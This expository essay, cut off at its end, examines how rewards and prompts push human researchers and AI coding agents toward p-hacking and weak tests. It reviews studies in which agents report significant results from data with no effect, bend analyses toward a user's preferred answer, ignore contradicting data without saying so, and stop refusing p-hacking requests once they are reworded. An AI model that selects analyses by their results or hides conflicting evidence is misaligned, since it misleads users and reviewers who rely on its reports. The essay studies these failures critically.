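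A regulator who must decide immediately on a single request will approve a product that only just meets its standard. A regulator who can ask for more research holds out for stronger evidence, even without committing to a standard in advance. But if research is costly, this makes the company give up too early, so the regulator does better to commit in advance to a more lenient standard. Henry and Ottaviani find that, once research is costly enough, society may do better still if the company decides when to apply, because the company then gives up on fewer good products. A developer who writes a reward function before training is like a regulator who has committed to a standard. If an agent's reward includes a penalty for time or computing, a very high standard of evidence could likewise teach the agent to abandon true hypotheses.

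Requiring a particular follow-up test doesn't always help. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a start-up that designs its own product demonstration and then faces one of two checks, which an investor chooses based on how the demonstration went. If either check is uninformative, the start-up does as well as it would with no checks. It can design the demonstration so that a promising outcome leads to the uninformative check, and the other check takes place only when the demonstration has already settled the question.

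An agent may also hide that a severe test is available. With a bar of 0.62, the chemist succeeds 89% of the time with the soft test and 58% with the severe one, so the chemist does better by saying that only the soft test is feasible. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies readers who commit to a rule for this situation. An agent will reveal all its options only if revealing more of them never leaves it worse off. The reader could, for instance, accept a positive result from the soft test only 65% of the time when the chemist offers no other test. The chemist would then succeed 58% of the time either way and gain nothing by hiding the severe test.

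## What does a reward for significant results do to an analysis?

The judge in the prosecutor example convicts once the probability of guilt reaches a threshold. Scientific journals more often apply a threshold to the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. A publication reward based on this threshold is easy to automate because a program can read the p-value from the analysis.

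Suppose the chemist runs the severe test three times on one compound. A dud gives a positive 10% of the time, so the chance that it gives at least two positives in three runs is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Two positives are therefore significant (p = 0.028), but a single positive is not (p = 0.27). The calculation uses only the behaviour of duds, not the prior, so a p-value of 0.028 doesn't mean that the compound has a 2.8% chance of being a dud. If only one compound in 100 blocked the enzyme, about three quarters of the compounds with two or more positives would be duds.

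If the chemist can't change the analysis after seeing the data, a reward for significance favours the severe test, because a correct p-value already accounts for how often a false hypothesis would pass. Duds pass the soft test so often that even three positives out of three have a p-value of 0.51. The chemist would need 14 positives in a row to reach significance, and fewer than half of all blockers would produce that many. With 60 blockers and 40 duds, three runs of the severe test earn the reward for 59 of the 100 compounds, compared with 31 for 14 runs of the soft test.

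### How searching defeats the threshold

The 5% threshold limits false positives only for a single test. If there is no effect and the chemist makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95^k

Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Making ten attempts is fine if the chemist reports all of them, but a reader who sees only the successful one will mistake it for a severe test. Reporting only the best of several analyses is called p-hacking.

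A researcher can also keep adding data, test after each addition, and stop at the first significant result. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often this produces a false positive. The next table compares their figures with those for independent attempts.

| Number of attempts or looks | Independent attempts | Looks at growing data |
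|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Repeated looks raise the false-positive rate less because each look shares most of its data with the one before. But the rate keeps rising, and a researcher willing to collect data indefinitely is certain to reach significance eventually. The chemist who stopped at a posterior of 0.95 was not certain to reach that threshold. The difference is that a significant result can still be evidence against the researcher's claim, like the late lead for heads in Salow's coin example. If a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, the result differs significantly from what a fair coin would give, but it strongly favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 60% of the time.

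### Flexible analysis in human research

Most p-hacking is probably subtler than running ten experiments and hiding nine. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments with no true effect and gave the simulated researcher four ordinary freedoms in collecting and analyzing the data.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
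| Report either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Include or leave out gender in the analysis | 11.7% |
| Include or drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment in which students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. After they adjusted for the age of each student's father, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.04. A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so this had to be a false positive. Their write-up at first left out the other measurements, a third song, and their repeated checks of the results as they came in.

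*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a real-world example, the food researcher Brian Wansink. His laboratory at Cornell University reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers persuade children to eat apples. Investigators later found that the laboratory had often divided up its data and reanalysed them in search of significant effects, and eighteen of its papers were retracted.

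Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, estimated how common this kind of selection is in psychology. They compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports tried to repeat earlier studies, but even among the others, only about half supported their first hypothesis.

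The 96% rate in ordinary papers is hard to explain without some kind of selection. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, honest reporting of all studies would give about 80% positive results. But comparing ordinary papers with registered reports doesn't show what causes the gap. Psychologists may leave failed studies unpublished, try several analyses, or rewrite the hypothesis to fit the result. They may also use registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would lower the 44% rate there without any misconduct in the ordinary papers.

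### Does selection for publication change the experiments too?

In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, the researcher mostly searches for a significant result after designing the experiment. But two of the four freedoms depend on the design, because the researcher can only choose between two outcome measures or drop a third condition if the experiment included them. An agent rewarded for significance could therefore learn to prefer experiments with many measures and conditions, which give it more results to choose from. Such an experiment might look more thorough than a simple one.

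*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a more direct effect on methods. Simulated laboratories test hypotheses, most of which are false, and earn credit for positive findings. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. The laboratories with the most credit start new ones, which copy their methods with small random changes, and old laboratories close.

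The laboratories start with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. Over many generations, effort falls to the minimum, because careless laboratories run more studies and get positive results from more of them. In the chemist's terms, the model's formula then puts the likelihood of a positive result at 0.80 if the hypothesis is true, as before, but at 0.67 instead of 0.05 if it is false, so a fairly severe test has become a soft one. Nobody in the model cheats, or even knows which methods are bad. When Smaldino and McElreath added replications and penalized laboratories whose findings failed, the decline slowed but did not stop.

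Of the human studies, Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is the closest to reward training, which also reinforces whatever successful attempts had in common. But its result assumes that careless methods are rewarded, and a simulation can't show how often they are. For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences over five decades. The average chance of detecting a small effect was about 24%, with no sign of improvement. This fits their model, although researchers could also have kept using small samples out of habit or for lack of money.

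A significance threshold has another weakness, even when the analysis is honest. The p-value compares the data with only one alternative, usually that there was no effect. A compound that bleaches the dye would give a highly significant result every time, and the chemist would earn the reward without running the control. The reward therefore favours experiments that severely test "no effect" but may only weakly test the explanation the chemist proposes.

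### Doubts about the damage to whole fields

It's less clear how far p-hacking has distorted science as a whole. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head and colleagues (2015) used software to collect p-values from many published papers. If researchers often adjust an analysis until it just passes the significance threshold, p-values should bunch slightly below 0.05. They found such bunching in many fields, but concluded that p-hacking's effect was weak compared with the real effects under study and probably hadn't changed the overall conclusions of most reviews that pool many studies.

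Researchers often round p-values to two decimal places, which creates artificial peaks. After allowing for this, Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, found no remaining evidence of a bump below 0.05.

Neither result rules out widespread p-hacking, because bunching just below 0.05 is a sign of only one kind. A researcher who stops at the first p-value under 0.05 will tend to report values close to it, but one who runs ten analyses and reports the best will often report something much smaller. A reward for crossing the threshold would encourage an automated scientist to stop at the first significant result, while a reward that kept growing as the p-value fell would encourage it to keep searching.

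### Coding agents with nothing to find

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write analysis code and run it. Researchers have given such agents data known to contain no effect, so any significant result is a mistake. The pressure to find significant results comes from the wording of the task. No one trained the agents to produce them, so the tests show habits the models already had.

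A slight preference for good-looking results is enough to cause trouble. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example in which an agent can report either of two analyses. It chooses the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so it leans towards the first analysis when the evidence looks strong. If there is no effect, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Among the cases in which the agent reports the first analysis, the share with a significant result is:

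2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0975

The false-positive rate has nearly doubled, even though the agent tried only two analyses and sometimes passed over a significant one.

Gunsilius and colleagues then gave four agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A researcher would have to report the best of about 15 independent tests to reach 54%, and of about 40 to reach 88%.

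The request was leading, since the only correct answer was that the data showed nothing compelling. The agents could also choose which question to test. Some tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less freedom. The study used real records, such as product reviews and Formula 1 results, and assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. The agent could choose only which pre-treatment facts to adjust for. Adjusting for a customer's past spending, for instance, can make a comparison of later spending more precise. The agent was told that a product team believed in the treatment and wanted to know whether the effect was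 significant. It had ten rounds to try different adjustments, saw the estimate and p-value each time, and chose which analysis to report.

Eleven models each analysed 240 experiments. Their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% and averaged 11.1%. The intended rate was 5%, but not all of the excess came from searching, because the first adjustment each model proposed, before it saw any results, already gave a rate of 7.5%. When He and colleagues made the models commit to an analysis for each batch of data before seeing that batch, the rate was 6.8%.

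The 11% is lower than the 40% that ten independent tests would have given because the ten analyses used the same people with the same treatment assignments, and changing the adjustment usually moved the p-value only a little. The study is worrying because the question in the prompt was fair. The prompt mentioned what the product team believed, but it didn't include an instruction to find an effect.

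An outsider can also detect this kind of selection without knowing the truth. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random subsets of the data. They divide how often the agent chooses the reported analysis when that analysis looks good by how often it chooses it overall, then multiply the reported p-value by this ratio to correct it. With a ratio of 2, for example, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant.

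Agents were asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data of a well-known minimum wage study. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it limited its search is therefore poor evidence that it didn't choose its analysis based on the result.

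### Telling the agent which answer is wanted

Other researchers have told the agent directly what the user hopes to find. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The mergers raised prices in three of six departments, and the effect built up over time until it averaged 4.17% across all departments. Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts. One asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, another said the user wanted to show that they do, and the third said the user wanted to show that they do not.

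The best models generally moved their estimates in the requested direction. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate under the neutral prompt, but their estimates fell sharply when the user wanted no effect. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more defensible ways to do the analysis and is better at guessing what the user wants. In their data, an analyst could use a correct method and still get only 1.8% by averaging over the whole period after the mergers, because the early months dilute the effect.

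The evidence for this pattern comes from fourteen models, and newer ones may behave differently. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest generation seems to resist prompts that give the agent a persona with strong opinions. However, such a persona puts less pressure on the agent than a user who says which result to show.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models produce 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of those teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so even researchers under no particular pressure can reach different answers from the same data.

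A separate model checked each analysis and rejected those with serious faults. It rejected 21% to 23% of the analyses written under the milder prompts and 53% to 57% of those written under the two prompts that encouraged the agent to seek confirmation. The check evidently caught some of the worst p-hacking. But among the analyses that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis was still 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. A reviewer who looks at one analysis at a time can recognise a bad method, but will have trouble telling when the agent chose a reasonable method because of the result it gave.

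Pressure can also change the conclusion without changing the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times under each prompt. One prompt was to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

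With Claude Code, this prompt raised the average share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. The agent often stated no standard of evidence, but it seldom relaxed one it had stated. Under the ordinary prompt, half of its conclusions included a rule from the plan, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the new prompt, only 2 in 20 did. Twelve of the 20 new plans had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

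Codex, the other agent, changed its verdict much less, from supporting the hypothesis in 3 of 20 runs to supporting it in 5 of 20. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of methods. But the hypothesis predicts negative estimates, so positive ones are evidence against it, and an agent following the instruction would be expected to produce fewer of them. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the fall may be chance, but it doesn't show that Codex resisted the instruction.

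A milder prompt, which told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, had little effect on either agent's estimates or verdicts. Claude Code seems to have responded to the instruction to select, and a user who gives that instruction has little reason to object to the result. But someone else who reads only the conclusion could be misled. If a grader rewarded the verdict, an agent could earn more reward by changing a few sentences, just as it could by exaggerating its confidence.

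Refusing an open request to p-hack isn't much protection either. According to He and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording such a request overcame the models' resistance.

### Choosing the model that labels the data

An automated scientist may also use a language model to produce the data. Social scientists, for example, now use models to label thousands of political speeches or social media posts, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. The researcher chooses the model, prompt and settings, and each choice can change the labels.

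Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels. They then compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

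These figures describe what a researcher could do by trying every combination. A researcher who chose one reasonable combination without looking at the results would still reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models, and for half with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false ones, so accidental errors wouldn't always help an agent seeking significant results. The error rate was highest for results near the 5% significance threshold, where it approached 70%.

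Baumann and colleagues distinguish relabelling the data from p-hacking because it changes the data, not the analysis. An agent could commit to a single statistical test and still get a significant result by changing the labels. Rerunning the test on those labels would not reveal the problem. Choosing a labelling model is also closer to choosing an experiment than to choosing an analysis, because the model is a measuring instrument. An agent trained with a reward for significant results might learn which models tend to produce differences between groups and choose one before seeing any labels.

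Such tricks may depend on the quirks of a particular model. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with known answers. In one, the model had to identify which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Presumably none were, because no suitable language model was publicly available then. In the other, it had to judge on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. When a combination produced a false effect with one model, they tried it on the next model released. The effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases in the peer review task and 72.7% in the calorie task. In a final test with a model released after they had published their plan, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

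The calorie figures are less convincing than they look, because some of the effects that disappeared may have been luck. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases, and they used only 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold nearly a third of the time, and would usually miss it on a second test. The peer reviews provide better evidence, because whenever a model attributed a review to AI, it was almost certainly wrong.

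## Do language models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

An agent can protect a hypothesis after the data are in by choosing a flattering analysis. If it designs its own experiments, it can also protect the hypothesis earlier by running only tests that are easy to pass. Or it can run a severe test and ignore a bad result. The write-up may look the same in either case, but rewarding informative experiments would do little for an agent that doesn't use what it learns.

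Several research groups have looked for both problems in models they had not trained with rewards for confidence, support or publication. Any later training experiment needs this baseline, because if a model already prefers soft tests, finding the same preference after training doesn't show that the reward caused it.

### Wason's task with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models (counting three twice, with and without reasoning) a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task. Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its best guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers, and is told whether they fit the rule. The model gets no feedback on its guesses, but the game counts as a success if any guess matches the rule.

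Suppose a game starts with 97, 67, 37, and the model guesses "descending primes". The numbers 89, 53, 11 fit that guess, so they make a compatible test. Jhaveri and colleagues used the starting triple for four hidden rules, in separate games: "all prime", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "no number larger than the one before". The compatible test would get a yes under all four. The numbers 9, 6, 4 make an incompatible test, and a yes would refute the guess and rule out "all prime" and "contains a prime".

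To classify the tests, a language model turned each guess into a short Python program that checked the next three numbers. The measure is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, as in Wason's study. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Ratio | Success with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
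| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

A ratio of 0.14 means that about one test in eight was incompatible with the current guess. Every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, but its opening guess was right in all nine, so its tests never led it to a correct answer.

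Jhaveri and colleagues found that models with higher ratios generally succeeded more often, both with and without reasoning, though they pooled the ordinary games with others whose prompts encouraged counterexamples. But reasoning mode raised success in all three Qwen3 models while their ratios fell, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from making better guesses from similar answers. The ratio also didn't reliably separate solved games from unsolved ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.85 in solved games and 0.56 in unsolved ones, but for Qwen3-8B with reasoning it was 0.10 in solved games and 0.15 in unsolved ones.

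The choice of hidden rules also makes the models look worse than they might elsewhere. Klayman and Ha showed that a compatible test can refute a guess that is broader than the rule, but not one that is narrower. Most of the hidden rules were broad. Seven in eight possible triples contain at least one odd number, so a guess at that rule will usually be too narrow. A few rules were narrow, such as the one requiring all cubes, which only about one triple in 11,000 satisfies. If a model guessed "exactly two odd numbers" in that game, nearly any compatible test would refute the guess. So a low ratio shows a preference for positive tests, which would be a good policy for the chemist looking for rare blockers.

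But a player can notice when compatible tests have stopped helping. Each time a compatible test gets a yes, the guess is less likely to be too broad. After ten yeses in a row, any remaining mistake is probably one that only an incompatible test can expose. In the games it failed to solve, Qwen3-32B with reasoning still made only about 5 of its 45 tests incompatible.

### When the guess is too narrow

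*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) introduces a game in which negative tests are nearly always the right choice. The model gets three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has up to 20 turns to find what they have in common. Here the rule is "animals", but the natural guess is something narrower, like "vertebrates". A positive test of that guess would try three more vertebrates, which can't refute it because all vertebrates are animals.

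GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, the most of the twelve models, and only 27% of its tests were positive. The models without extended reasoning solved 33% to 41% of the games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. Across the twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Positive testing was also associated with failure in a statistical model of all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between the language models.

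GPT-5.2-Chat's 27% corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7, higher than the 1.79 average of Wason's six most successful students. So a preference for compatible tests isn't a fixed property of language models, and some newer ones may have lost it. It's less clear whether these newer models choose tests to suit the problem. A model that always chose negative tests would do well in this game but badly in one where its guesses were too broad.

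A negative test can also fail to expose a wrong guess. If a model guesses "vertebrates" but the rule is "animals", testing three spoons will get a no, as the guess predicts, while testing three beetles will get a yes and refute the guess. To run the useful test, the model has to think of the broader category, or at least of an animal that isn't a vertebrate. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because some models are better at imagining alternatives, which would help them both guess and test.

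Real experiments are also noisy, so an agent has to decide when to repeat one. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested five models on searches for the best candidate, such as the best protein variant, where a high reading could mean a good candidate or a lucky measurement. Repeating the measurement is a fairly severe test of the claim that the candidate is good. In a simulated search, one model relied too much on single readings, while others repeated too many measurements and tried too few new candidates.

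The models that over-tested mostly seemed to do so because they couldn't think of new candidates to test. They repeated fewer measurements when given a list of untried candidates, while a running summary of their own readings changed the repeat rate by at most five percentage points. That doesn't look like an attempt to protect a belief. Whatever their cause, the errors made the results worse, since every model's final choice in the simulated search was worse than that of a basic scripted strategy.

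### Predicting that nothing will happen

A model is unlikely to look for a result it hasn't thought of, and in most experiments one possible result is that the expected effect doesn't exist. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the background and open question from preprints (papers posted before peer review) and asked them for hypotheses. They had 6,749 of the preprints' authors rate the models' ideas. Separately, they counted how often the preprints' authors and the models had predicted no effect, excluding the routine "no difference" that researchers write down only to reject it.

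Researchers predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers predicted no effect, no model did. In one example, researchers predicted that six months of a politically different social media feed would leave hostility between parties unchanged, while GPT-4o proposed that more content from the other side would reduce it.

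Some authors may have known from preliminary results that there was no effect, which would give them an unfair advantage. Humans also rarely predict no effect, so the gap is large in relative terms but amounts to less than one paper in a hundred. A model that predicts an effect could still design an experiment that could show there is none. The greater danger is that it leaves "no effect" out of its hypotheses. A control that could reveal that there is no effect would then look less valuable, much as the dye control looked worthless to a chemist who hadn't thought of bleaching.

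It isn't clear where the habit comes from. Bao and colleagues compared three models trained to follow instructions with their base versions, which hadn't had that training. Two of the trained models predicted no effect less often than their base versions, by 71% and 91%, but the third did so 3% more often.

### Tests and results in scientific tasks

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The tasks were closer to laboratory work than number games or lists of hypotheses are. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In others it had to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained, the structure of a molecule or the wiring of a circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or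 GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around the model that formats its prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled a sample of the traces, which record what each agent wrote, did and saw. It read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and marked every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, with a supporting quotation. It also linked these items, for example a hypothesis to its test, or a result to the judgement it informed. Ríos-García and colleagues searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to a test, which counts as an untested claim, or a result with no link to any later step, which counts as ignored evidence.

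| Share of traces with the pattern | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No belief revised at any point | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |

In one trace, the agent was trying to identify a molecule and asked for every structure that matched its formula. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the right one. The agent said it should compare them with its data, but then started guessing structures one at a time without using the list. In another trace, the agent decided from one spectrum that the molecule contained an acetyl group and moved on to a different measurement without checking that conclusion.

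These are recognisable failures, but it is easy to read too much into the percentages. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models and the one that used the most tools, also has the highest rate. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% for revision is not a success rate. The figures for unresolved contradictions come closer to measuring how often agents disregard a refutation, and they are much lower than 68%.

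The true rates of untested claims and ignored evidence could also be a good deal lower, especially in long traces, because of how the traces were labelled. Both are identified by missing links, and the labelling model was instructed to omit a link when in doubt. It also saw only 20 messages at a time, so a result that the agent used 30 messages later could look ignored. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels in 25 traces, slightly more than they agreed with each other, but agreement about the labels that are present doesn't show that no links are missing.

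Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determined the agents' success. The model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance they could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds can't repair these habits, but both scaffolds they compared were simple loops that let the model decide what to do next. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about other designs, such as a scaffold that blocks a conclusion until the agent has tried to refute it.

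In another experiment, agents continued from partway through an earlier run after its steps were replayed. When the earlier run had failed and the replay covered nearly all of it, success fell to 12% or less in identifying ions or molecules but stayed at 40% or more in a machine learning task. Agents may find it hard to abandon a mistaken line of reasoning, but in the ion task the replayed steps would also have used up some of the limited sample.

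### Not finding the evidence, or not using it

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested newer models and recorded the point at which each went wrong. They generated small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, and asked a question with a known answer. The agent could search the documents and open any of them. In some runs, the user first suggested a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu compared these with runs that had no suggestion, and checked how often the agent's searches found a document that supported the right answer.

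| Model | Accuracy lost after the wrong suggestion (points) | Fall in how often searches found counter-evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost over 40 points, and their searches became much less likely to find evidence against the suggestion. This is close to choosing a test that is unlikely to disprove the suggestion, since a search for support will usually find some. For Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, searches found counter-evidence about as often as before, so these models must have either not opened it or read it and still answered wrongly. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not lose any points.

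The order of search results did influence Opus 5 in another experiment. One document on the first page of results supported the right answer and one supported a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made Opus 5 choose that answer 26 percentage points more often. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the other 142 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 of 200 runs and still chose the wrong answer in 69% of them. Both models had only three tool calls per run, so neither could check much.

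In a cleaner version of the replay experiment from the same study, Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of either ten steps on a dead end or ten equally long steps that led in no particular direction. Neither history used up any of the agent's own search budget. Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely to switch to a productive strategy after the dead-end history than after the other one. For the other eight models, the difference was between 0 and 17.4 points, so most of them could still change course.

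Xiao and Yu also tried telling agents to look for counter-evidence or to read both sides. Some agents opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, while others became more accurate with little change in what they opened. An experimenter who only counts refuting tests can therefore miss whether an agent has become better or worse at using the results.

### Data that contradict what the model knows

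What a model learned in training may also suggest a wrong answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. They edited the data behind each question, removing the evidence for the right answer in one version and reversing it in another so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

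With the original data, agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% accuracy, but they still answered 83% correctly with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was right on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched when the evidence was reversed. Only 41% of runs met this standard. Two GPT-5.6 models were 94% and 100% accurate but scored 35% and 33% for grounding.

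In one run, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". That is reasonable in a multiple-choice test, where you can find the answer by ruling out the alternatives. The agents' behavior with reversed data is harder to excuse. They followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

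A good scientist might also keep the original answer. Someone who is nearly certain that PECAM1 marks these cells should suspect a labelling error before giving up the idea, just as a chemist who starts at 0.95 remains fairly confident after one negative result. But that scientist would say that the data disagreed, whereas in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The agents disclosed more when Zhang and Li required them to state whether the data supported their answers. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs that ignored reversed data, compared with 84% of the runs that followed it.

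The agents could usually analyse the data well enough. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the original data barely changed. With the codes, the Claude agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Eighteen questions from one field are a small sample, and the codes may have removed other useful clues. Still, the size of the change suggests that these agents often ignore a refuting result because they already have an answer, and much less often because they can't interpret it.

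Ordinary grading wouldn't reveal that an agent had ignored its data. Zhang and Li had the benchmark's scoring program and two language model judges score the runs on reversed data against the original answer key. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, each gave a run that ignored the data a higher score than one that followed them. On unedited data, such a grader gives an agent that remembers the answer as much credit as one that tests it.

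## What do AI scientist systems do across a whole study?

An AI scientist that takes a study from idea to paper has several chances to protect its hypothesis. It can choose an easy test, report only favorable results, or make results up. It can also write a misleading paper through incompetence, and readers often can't tell from the paper alone which of these happened. Evaluators have therefore begun to examine the code, data and logs behind the papers.

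### Choosing what to be tested on

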